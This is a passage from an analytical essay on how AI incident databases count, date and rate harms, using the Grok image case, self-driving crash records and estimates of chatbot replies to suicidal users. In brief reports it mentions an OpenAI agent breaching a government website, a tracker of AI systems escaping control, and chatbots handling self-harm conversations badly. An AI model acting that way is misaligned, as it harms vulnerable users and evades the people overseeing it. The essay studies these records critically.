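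The AI Incident Database covers most of the episode in one record, *Incident 1329*, which has 29 reports. Its editors made another record, *Incident 1385*, for altered photographs of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis. The editors note that this incident is part of the first, and *Report 6887*, a Mother Jones article, belongs to both. In a third record, *Incident 1643*, a Wyoming woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of explicit images from a photograph of her as a child. Each record counts as one incident, although the first may cover millions of images.

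AIM produced at least eight entries on Grok's sexualised images. The earliest, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), is from January 2, and four more had appeared by January 8. AIM's four-day limit on adding articles cannot explain why these five are separate, because each came within two days of the one before, so the merging software must have classified them as different events. The latest of the eight, the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), is more plausibly a separate event, because it concerns images that Grok made after X had introduced restrictions.

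### Harm with no identifiable victim

Some AI systems may harm a society without observably harming any one person. Paeth and colleagues cite an AIID record about YouTube, which allegedly recommended more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. They find it unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society.

AIID editors can list an abstract interest as a harmed party. For the main Grok record, they listed "General public", "Privacy" and "Epistemic integrity" (people's ability to know what is true) alongside Renée Good and Jess Asato, a British politician. A researcher who added up harmed parties would count the general public as one, the same as Good or Asato.

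Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a classification scheme for AIID records that separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators often cannot tell whether an intangible harm definitely happened or only might have. Clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate the differences between annotators.

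The AIID seems to have become stricter about these cases. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that it chose to index harms to society as incidents. Under the 2026 rule for studies without identifiable cases, editors might classify a new report like the YouTube one as an issue, while the old record remains an incident. The number of recorded harms to society could fall after October 2026 even if recommendation systems did as much damage as before.

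### Where an incident happened

One of the news reports in the main Grok record begins with a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a photograph of herself on New Year's Eve. Suppose a user in India asked Grok to alter a photograph like hers, and a server in Ireland produced the image. The developer is American, so the incident would be connected to four countries.

Suppose an AI system developed in the United States harmed someone in Brazil. If the United States counted incidents by the developer's location and Brazil counted them by the victim's, both would include this incident, and adding the national totals would count it twice. If the rules were reversed, neither country would include it. National totals can be added without these errors only if every country uses the same rule.

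Regulators in different countries can act on the same incident without agreeing on where it happened. Conger and colleagues report that the governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States all started investigations into Grok's images. A database of official investigations could therefore list at least four cases, while the AIID has one main record.

The standard fields for an AIID incident cover the developer, the organisation or person using the system, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but not the location. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to mention a location in the title or description when readers need it, but researchers cannot reliably use these mentions to sort incidents by country. Georgetown's scheme records locations, though as of 2024 annotators had applied it to only 214 incidents.

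Mengesha and colleagues used AIM's country filter to select incidents in the United States, so their AIM figures depend on how the software assigns countries. An entry about an American chatbot and a Canadian victim might be included or excluded depending on whether the software uses the chatbot's country or the victim's.

### How the AIID chooses a date

Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for the date of an incident:

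1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date of the first harm, if the episode was ongoing.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a connected series.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
5. The date of the first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the main source.

For a car crash, editors can usually stop at the first option. For a long episode, the second and third options assign all the harm to the year the episode began. The main Grok record is dated December 25, 2025, so it counts toward 2025, although eight of the nine busiest days that Conger and colleagues examined were in January 2026.

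The last three options usually give incidents a later date, because lawsuits and news reports follow the harm. Suppose a product causes 100 incidents a year from its launch, and for 30 of each year's incidents editors can find only the date of a lawsuit filed two years later. The database would show 70 incidents in each of the first two years and 100 in each year after that. The product would appear to become 43 percent more harmful in its third year.

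The Dutch record is dated September 1, 2018, and the scandal became public that year. But one of its six reports, Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), opens with a woman who received a letter from the tax authority in 2012. If her case was the first known harm, the 2026 order of preference would move the record's date back six years. Even 2012 might not be the right starting point, since Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when officials introduced the algorithm. They also find no clear end date, because some families had lost their children to foster care.

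Editors sometimes choose a less accurate date on purpose. The Wyoming case happened earlier in 2026, but its record is dated August 15, the date of a Washington Post report. The editors explain in a note that a more specific chronology could help people identify the victim. Using the later date protects her and has little effect on a yearly count, but a researcher studying incidents by month would put the case in the wrong month.

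### One campaign of 500 calls

A fraud or disinformation campaign can have one organiser and hundreds of targets. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors may treat such a campaign as one incident if it was a bounded operation with the same actors, tools and aims. They usually prefer separate incidents if sources independently document different victims, dates or countries. A campaign and an event within it can also each have a record, as with the Grok images and the altered photographs of Renée Good. Compilers of mass-killing lists, by contrast, normally have to count either a spree or its parts.

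Suppose fraudsters clone a bank manager's voice and make 500 calls to 400 people in four countries, and 40 of those people lose money. The next year, three unconnected groups each target a different country. Each group makes 100 calls to 80 people, ten of whom lose money.

| Unit of counting | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | 3 | up 200% |
| Country | 4 | 3 | down 25% |
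| Victim who lost money | 40 | 30 | down 25% |
| Person called | 400 | 240 | down 40% |
| Call | 500 | 300 | down 40% |

Fewer people lost money in the second year, and fraudsters made fewer calls, but the number of campaigns tripled. An analyst who knew only the number of campaigns would conclude that the problem was getting worse.

Under the AIID's rules, the count for the first year would depend on how many journalists covered the operation. If there were a single news report about the whole operation, editors would probably create one record. If newspapers in each country covered their own victims in detail, editors could create four national records and a fifth for the campaign. Atherton and McGregor rule out the largest counts by telling editors not to create records merely to cover every target or transaction.

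The number of victims also depends on who counts as one. If bank staff stopped another ten people from sending money, including those near harms would raise the total from 40 to 50. Editors may also treat an incident as starting when fraudsters first use the fake voice on a target, whether or not anyone pays. All 400 people called could then arguably be counted. Counting calls would avoid the question of who was harmed, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported.

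### Severity ratings in place of victim counts

Compilers who cannot count victims can try to rate how serious each incident was. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to do this for AIID records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the models' ratings with those of human experts.

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of the same ten incidents, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Statisticians usually describe values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair agreement.

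Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, but the weighted version gives larger ones a bigger penalty, equal to the square of the distance between the ratings. If one reviewer chooses 2 and the other 3, the penalty is 1. If they choose 1 and 4, it is 9. The formula is

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The expected penalty is the average penalty the reviewers would get if their ratings were paired at random, with each reviewer still using each rating as often as they did. A kappa of 0.31 therefore means that the reviewers' average penalty was 69 percent of the expected penalty.

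Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 possible harms occurred. They agree that 80 did not and that five did, and they disagree about the other 15, so they agree 85 percent of the time. But because both usually answered "no", chance alone would produce agreement of about 78 percent, and kappa is only 0.31. Most AI incidents probably involve only a few of MIT's ten types of harm, so something similar may have happened in the pilot. Even then, the reviewers would have disagreed mainly about cases in which at least one of them saw a harm, and those cases matter most for a severity count.

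The small sample makes the result uncertain. In the invented example, a rough 95 percent interval for kappa runs from about 0 (no better than chance) to 0.63 (substantial agreement). MIT's interval could be wider, because its 100 pairs come from only ten incidents, and a reviewer who misreads one report may get several ratings wrong. MIT also chose the incidents by risk category rather than at random, taking one from each of seven categories and an extra one from each of the three most common. With two reviewers, one person's unusual judgement can also have a large effect.

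The pilot is still a reason not to treat severity ratings as a substitute for counting victims. Turanovic and colleagues' coders agreed far more closely on mass shootings, although their test was even smaller and used a different scale.

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, at 0.31. A model can apply its own standard more steadily than the reviewers did, though it could still be consistently wrong. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its classifications 94 percent of the time. MIT plans to reclassify every AIID report with a newly chosen model and revised instructions. Reclassifying the whole archive should prevent a break in the series, but severity trends calculated before and after the update may differ.

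Automatic classification can also put related incidents in different categories. In the MIT categories shown on the AIID's pages, the main Grok record falls under discrimination and toxicity, while the altered photographs of Renée Good, which editors describe as part of the same incident, fall under malicious actors and misuse.

Compensation reflects the rules of the scheme as well as the harm, so it is an imperfect measure of severity. About 60 percent of recognised parents in the Dutch scandal received €30,000, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer. That was the legal minimum, so the payments do not show which of these parents lost more.

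### Legal thresholds

Governments that require companies to report AI incidents also have to decide how serious a harm must be before it is reported, and Mengesha and colleagues compare how the main laws do this. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents" to national authorities, while providers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks report to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, are narrower. They apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models, and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

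The EU's definition is the broadest of the three, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it still excludes many harms most people would consider serious. A law limited to catastrophes would exclude even more of them. Even a very large number of sexualised images might not qualify if the law defined catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage.

Any law that sets a minimum number of victims for a single incident also needs to define which harms belong to the same incident. Suppose a company must report any incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A faulty update then causes its medical chatbot to give wrong doses for six weeks, and 72 people are seriously injured, with 24 in each of three countries and no more than four on any one day.

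| What makes the injuries one incident | Incidents | Most injuries in one incident | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same faulty update | 1 | 72 | Yes |
| The same update and country | 3 | 24 | No |
| The same update and day | at least 18 | 4 | No |
| The same patient | 72 | 1 | No |

The company would have a reason to argue for a narrow boundary, because splitting the harm into separate incidents would free it from the duty to report. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had the opposite incentive. If a law referred to a single incident without defining it, regulators and courts would face the same problem that arose when the insurance form did not define an occurrence.

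If every harm from the same model counted as one incident, almost any widely used chatbot might eventually pass a threshold of 50, even if the errors were unrelated and years apart. Grouping only harms that share a fault and occur within a limited period would avoid this, but investigators would have to identify the fault first. They may need the company's own data to do so, and the company might not yet have a duty to report anything.

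These laws are unlikely to give researchers a better public count soon. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and neither American law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents.

### Incidents with a known victim, place and date

Many AI incidents are much easier to count than these. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the AIID has one record for the crash. In other recorded incidents, a security robot ran over a child in a shopping mall, and Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition error. Compilers could apply a victim threshold or a 24-hour rule to such cases almost as easily as they do to killings.

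However, incidents that cause physical harm do not always get separate records. The AIID also has a composite record called "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", which contains 22 reports and is dated June 2016. A chart of the database by year would put all of these crashes in 2016, whenever they happened. Paeth and colleagues explain that news reports and official investigations often group such crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart.

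Each crash has a time, a place and a list of injured people, even if the AIID record does not include them. Researchers can look for those facts in police files or in the crash reports that companies file with regulators, and then split the composite record into one record per crash. Similar files may not exist for the Grok images or the YouTube recommendations.

Researchers could therefore build a more reliable series by counting only deaths and physical injuries, but it would cover a narrower subject, much as a list of public shootings leaves out most family killings. It would exclude the Dutch scandal and the Grok images, although they affected far more people than most crashes do. It also would not settle disputes about what caused the physical harm, such as those over Minab and Tumbler Ridge.

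## What rising AI incident counts show when checked against other records

### Totals for 2024 to 2026

Both main news-based databases of AI incidents show a steep rise. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, reports 362 incidents in the AIID for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022. AIM's monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

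The AIID's 55 percent increase is too large to be due to chance (z = 5.3 on the square-root test). Stanford HAI notes that the two databases show the same pattern although they track incidents differently. But both rely mainly on journalists, so wider coverage of AI would raise both counts even if AI caused no more harm than before.

AIM's growth may also have slowed. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, AIM added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025. If that figure counts the same kind of entry as Stanford HAI's, AIM's monthly average for the six months to January 2026 was no higher than its 2025 average, despite the January peak.

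Editors keep adding incidents from past years to the AIID, as both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warn. RockCyber, a security consultancy, notes that the 2025 edition of the AI Index had already given 233 incidents for 2024, so the 2026 edition seems to have reused that number. If so, comparing it with the 362 for 2025 is fair, because each count was made soon after its year ended. Comparing the 362 with a fresh count for 2024 would probably show a smaller rise, because 2024 has had more time for late additions.

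The figures for 2026 are harder to compare. Record numbers on the front page of the AI Incident Database had reached 1697 by September, but they do not give a yearly count because a new record can describe an old incident. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from September 14, about 18,935 by November 10, and about 19,533 by December 1. Over that period, the total grew by roughly 24 entries a day, or 740 a month.

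The rate of 740 a month is more than double the average of 326, but it includes hazards, which Stanford HAI's figures leave out. Of the first 17 entries that AIM listed for December 1, 11 were incidents. At that ratio, about 480 of the 740 would be incidents. Because the sample is so small, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 610, a range that includes both no growth since January and a near doubling.

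The December 1 entries also show how much the total depends on AIM's rules. The hazards included a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse. Two of the 11 incidents covered the same attack on Canadian government networks, and one of them also covered a British test on a simulated network.

### News coverage and reporting delays

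The OECD says on the monitor's page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more media attention. Suppose the monitor finds 100 incidents among 10,000 AI news events one year and 300 among 40,000 a few years later. The count has tripled, but the share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

A fall in the share of AI news events that involve harm suggests that journalists have not simply turned from other AI stories to stories about harm. It does not show that AI has become safer to use, because the number of AI news events is a poor measure of how much people are exposed to AI. A boom in AI stocks would add thousands of business stories and lower the share without changing how often a chatbot harms someone.

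Shares of coverage can also mislead when analysts compare types of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a growing share of coverage, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. The number of incidents in a theme can rise every year while its share falls, if the total is growing faster.

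Incident databases sometimes generate news themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AIID blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Such publicity may lead other reporters to look for cases, which the AIID's editors can then add.

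The delay between an incident and its first report differs greatly by type. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving vehicles, but a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. A count on December 31 would miss 47 percent of the year's incidents if every report came exactly 170 days after its incident, but almost none if every report came after one day.

A change in the mix of incidents could therefore look like growth. If quickly reported incidents replaced slowly reported ones, year-end counts would rise even if the number of incidents each year stayed the same. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

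The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because a few very late reports can pull a mean far above the median. The one-day delay for deepfakes may also be partly an artefact, because the delay appears to be zero whenever AIID editors have to date an incident by its first report.

AIM has a similar problem with old events. An entry from November 9, 2026 describes South Korean students who cheated in exams with smart glasses, but its summary dates the cases to 2023. An entry from the next day covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator, and the software classified it as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. A chart based on entry dates would place both the cheating and the breach in November 2026.

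### Self-driving cars in California

To tell a rise in harm from a rise in news coverage, analysts need a record that does not depend on journalists. California requires every company that tests self-driving vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and the total miles it drives each year. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the AIID. One of them, Sean McGregor, wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the database.

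From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation with a lag of up to six months | 0.199, at two months |
| Months placed in the same phase | 15.3%, compared with 9.7% expected by chance |
| Kappa for phases | 0.062 |
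| Change points in the state series that also appear in the AIID | 2 of 5 |

A correlation of 0.123 means one series accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. No lag of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation, so slow reporting is probably not the main reason for the mismatch.

The low correlation is partly due to small monthly counts. Suppose California had an average of ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID recorded a random 7 percent of them. The AIID would be an unbiased sample, but the correlation between its monthly counts and the true counts would still be only about 0.4. The margin of error around the observed correlation of 0.123 extends up to about 0.33, so random gaps alone probably do not explain a result this low.

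The two records also cover different events. The AIID's 75 self-driving incidents include Tesla cars under human supervision and crashes outside California, such as the one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. California's reports cover only collisions in the state's own testing programme. The difference Abraham and colleagues measured therefore reflects inclusion rules as well as the effect of news coverage.

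For the test of phases, they sorted each month into one of six stages borrowed from the study of epidemics:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The agreement figures in the table give a kappa of (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts, while the state series was never in the first stage. The two could therefore agree in at most 39 months, and they agreed in 13. An analyst using only the AIID would have misjudged the state's stage most of the time, mainly because the AIID recorded no incidents in so many months.

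The number of months is unclear. January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, while 85 months ending in February 2025 would start in February 2018. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to results this weak, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce them.

The change points are months when a statistical method detected a lasting shift in the level of a series. The method found them in the state series in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found three in the AIID, two of which (February 2021 and November 2024) matched those in the state series. Abraham and colleagues think the AIID missed shifts caused by the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

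Even the two matches are weak evidence that the AIID follows the state series. The dates of the shifts are all multiples of five months apart, which suggests that the software checked for shifts only at every fifth month, leaving about 14 possible dates. If the AIID's three shifts fell at random among those dates, at least two would match the state series' five shifts about a quarter of the time.

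Abraham and colleagues also compared incidents with miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024, the only period for which they had mileage data. The monthly incident count was almost flat. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the data are consistent with a monthly change between a fall of 0.065 and a rise of 0.019.

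The paper concludes that growing deployment, rather than increasing risk, drives the number of incidents, but this goes further than the result allows. The count hardly changed in those four years, so there was no increase to attribute to deployment. The data fit a falling rate better than a rising one, but they cannot rule out that driving became no safer per mile.

In a final test, Abraham and colleagues interpreted the AIID's reports using their own knowledge instead of a statistical model. They left out Tesla and focused on California. The reports showed the arrival of the self-driving company Waymo in February 2016, a Cruise incident in June 2022 as that company expanded, and the October 2023 incident that led Cruise to leave the market. They take this as evidence that experts can make sound judgements from incident reports.

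But the test was not blind, because the same researchers had already seen the state data and knew the industry's history. The two Cruise dates also come six and two months after the nearest shifts in the state data. In a stronger test, experts who had not seen California's figures would date the changes from the AIID's reports.

Changes in reporting rules can also make mandatory records inconsistent over time. Suppose a state receives 100 collision reports a year, 40 of them for minor damage, and then stops requiring those 40. Reported collisions would fall by 40 percent even if the actual number of collisions stayed the same. If news coverage also stayed the same, an analyst who trusted the state's record would conclude that journalists had begun to exaggerate. Multiplying the earlier counts by a comparability ratio of 0.6 would correct the series, if the old reports separated minor damage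 from the rest.

### Deepfakes without a mandatory record

No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues built a substitute measure of exposure. They added up the stars that users had given to eight face-swapping and similar projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They also adjusted for Google searches for the word "deepfake", as a measure of public attention.

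The AIID recorded 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed there through September 2025. Changing the half-life used for the stars and several other settings did not remove this shift.

The result does not depend on those settings, but GitHub stars may still be a poor measure of exposure. Stars reflect programmers' interest, and one person using a commercial app can make thousands of images without visiting GitHub. If use grew faster than stars did, deepfakes could appear to become more harmful per use when they had only become more common.

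The label for the recent period also depended on judgement. Under the written rules, it would have been "endemic mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic unmitigated" because no outside action had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. Yet they also report that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced deepfake risk significantly, although this apparent success is based on only a handful of incidents before 2023.

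### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Besides searching incident records, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm chatbots had handled badly. No source counts these directly, so they combined several:

1. **Users.** They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, the roughly 18 percent who were American, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI services. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
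2. **Exposure.** OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to every chatbot.
3. **Undesired responses.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that 60 percent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.
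4. **Harm.** They multiplied each month's conversations by the share for that month and added up the results.

The paper estimates that exposure rose from 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while undesired conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The undesired share therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level, because undesired conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. The paper gives this change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction.

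The two estimates are not independent, because harm is exposure multiplied by OpenAI's shares:

undesired share for the year = sum of (monthly conversations × monthly share) ÷ sum of monthly conversations

If the true number of conversations were twice as high in every month, both totals would double and the share would not change. The share was 60 percent in every month of 2024, so it was also 60 percent for the year. The fall to 33 percent comes entirely from the lower monthly shares in OpenAI's figures, which apply from August 2025. User numbers determine only how much weight each month gets.

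A rough reconstruction shows this, assuming that weekly US users rose steadily from about 75 million in January 2025 to 243 million in December.

| Months in 2025 | Conversations (millions) | Undesired share | Undesired conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.50 | 60% | 3.30 |
| August and September | 2.46 | 20% | 0.49 |
| October to December | 4.44 | 8% | 0.36 |
| Whole year | 12.40 | 33% | 4.15 |

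About four-fifths of the year's estimated harm came before August. The estimated number of undesired conversations fell from about 650,000 in July to 126,000 in December, even though the yearly total rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

All of this depends on how well OpenAI's shares describe real conversations. The company tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the 60 percent figure may be too high for ordinary ones. It published nothing on models older than GPT-4o, so the share for early 2024 is an assumption. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its product has improved, although it has better data on it than anyone else.

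Applying the shares to other companies' chatbots may exaggerate the fall. Suppose those chatbots handled 40 percent of the conversations from August and did not improve. The yearly share would then have fallen much less, to about 44 percent instead of 33 percent, and undesired conversations would have reached about 5.5 million.

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", which means more exposure but less harm per conversation. In their simulation, this classification had a probability of 58.6 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating". The simulation drew the harm and exposure estimates independently, although an error in the number of conversations would affect both and largely cancel out. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how certain the conclusion is.

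A reader who relied on the sixfold rise in matching AIID records would have thought chatbots were becoming more dangerous, but the estimate suggests that they did more harm in total and less per conversation.

### Companies' internal records and new trackers

Companies can find incidents that journalists never hear about. In September 2026, Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. If the process makes reporting easier for staff, the number of reports will probably rise even if the models behave as before.

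Ten days later, a much larger figure became public. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of episodes at AI companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating the episodes.

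The jump from six incidents to tens of thousands of episodes is weak evidence of how fast the danger grew in those ten days. The six were cases that one company chose to disclose, while the larger figure covers episodes under investigation at more than one company. Most of these episodes would not qualify under the AIID's current guide because they involved no harm or near harm, and the guide would normally exclude those that stayed within testing. Even so, if 20,000 episodes became public and editors accepted 1 percent as separate incidents, the AIID would gain 200 records, more than half its total for 2025.

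According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a new tracker from Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience also showed a sharp rise in incidents in which AI systems escaped control. It recorded 306 in July 2026, up 94 percent from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far.

The yearly total makes the rise from June to July look smaller. If it runs to the end of July, the first five months had 1,200 incidents, or 240 a month. In that case, June was unusually quiet, and July was only 28 percent above the January-to-May average. Starting a comparison in a quiet period exaggerates growth, as starting the FBI's active-shooter series in 2000 did. The centre set up this tracker in February 2026, so its methods may still have been changing, and it must have collected the January figures later.

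### Growing harm, growing use and growing attention

Total harm from chatbots can rise with use even if each conversation becomes safer. If people hold three times as many conversations and each is half as likely to go badly, total harm rises by half. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know the rate of harm, while a health service planning for new patients needs to know the total. The chatbot estimate is consistent with both a safer product and more total harm, so evidence of growing use does not by itself show that the harm is less serious.

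The rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, as Daniel Atherton, the editor who has added most of the AIID's incidents, told Booth. But a general increase in attention should raise every category, and Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Incidents of malicious AI use, especially for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022.

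That contrast makes it more likely that malicious use really increased, although journalists may also have lost interest in discrimination as deepfake scams became a bigger story. A language model assigned the categories, and nobody had fully validated its classifications. We also can't tell from counts of malicious use whether each use of AI became more dangerous, because nobody knows how many scams people attempted.

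In a survey that does not depend on news coverage, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that 8 percent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. But among those with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share reporting one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent.

The average number of incidents per affected organisation probably rose, but the published ranges are not enough to confirm this because they leave out 28 percent of affected organisations in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025. If most of those left out had more than five incidents, the fall in their share could offset the rise in the middle range. Organisations also used more AI in 2025 and may have become better at noticing problems.

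Other evidence of growing harm concerns the severity of incidents rather than their number. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI systems that act with little supervision, argues that the most severe incidents are getting worse. Its examples go from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. It also argues that the systems' abilities are improving faster than their reliability.

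As the number of incidents grows, the worst one tends to be more severe, even if each incident is as dangerous as before. Suppose one incident in 10,000 causes a death. Among 1,000 incidents, there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one death, but among 50,000 the chance is over 99 percent. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so growing use could account for some of the change they describe. People also give more capable systems riskier tasks, which could make a typical incident worse, and a list of notable cases is not enough to separate this effect from that of growing use.

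Others argue that underreporting matters more than any of these trends. Atherton told Booth that news reports worldwide cover only a fraction of the harm people experience, and that not all of those reports reach the AIID. The OECD also expects AIM to contain only some of the world's incidents. They are almost certainly right that the number of incidents is undercounted. The AIID has two records of chatbots and self-harm for 2024, compared with an estimated 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses. Suicides are far rarer than bad responses, but the gap is still enormous.

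Underreporting distorts the trend only when the share of incidents found changes, but when that share is small, it can change by a large proportion without anyone noticing. If the AIID had found 2 percent of qualifying incidents in 2024 and 3.1 percent in 2025, that change alone would explain the rise from 233 to 362. If the share had fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent, the same counts would mean that the real number of incidents had doubled. No one has measured that share for AI incidents as a whole.
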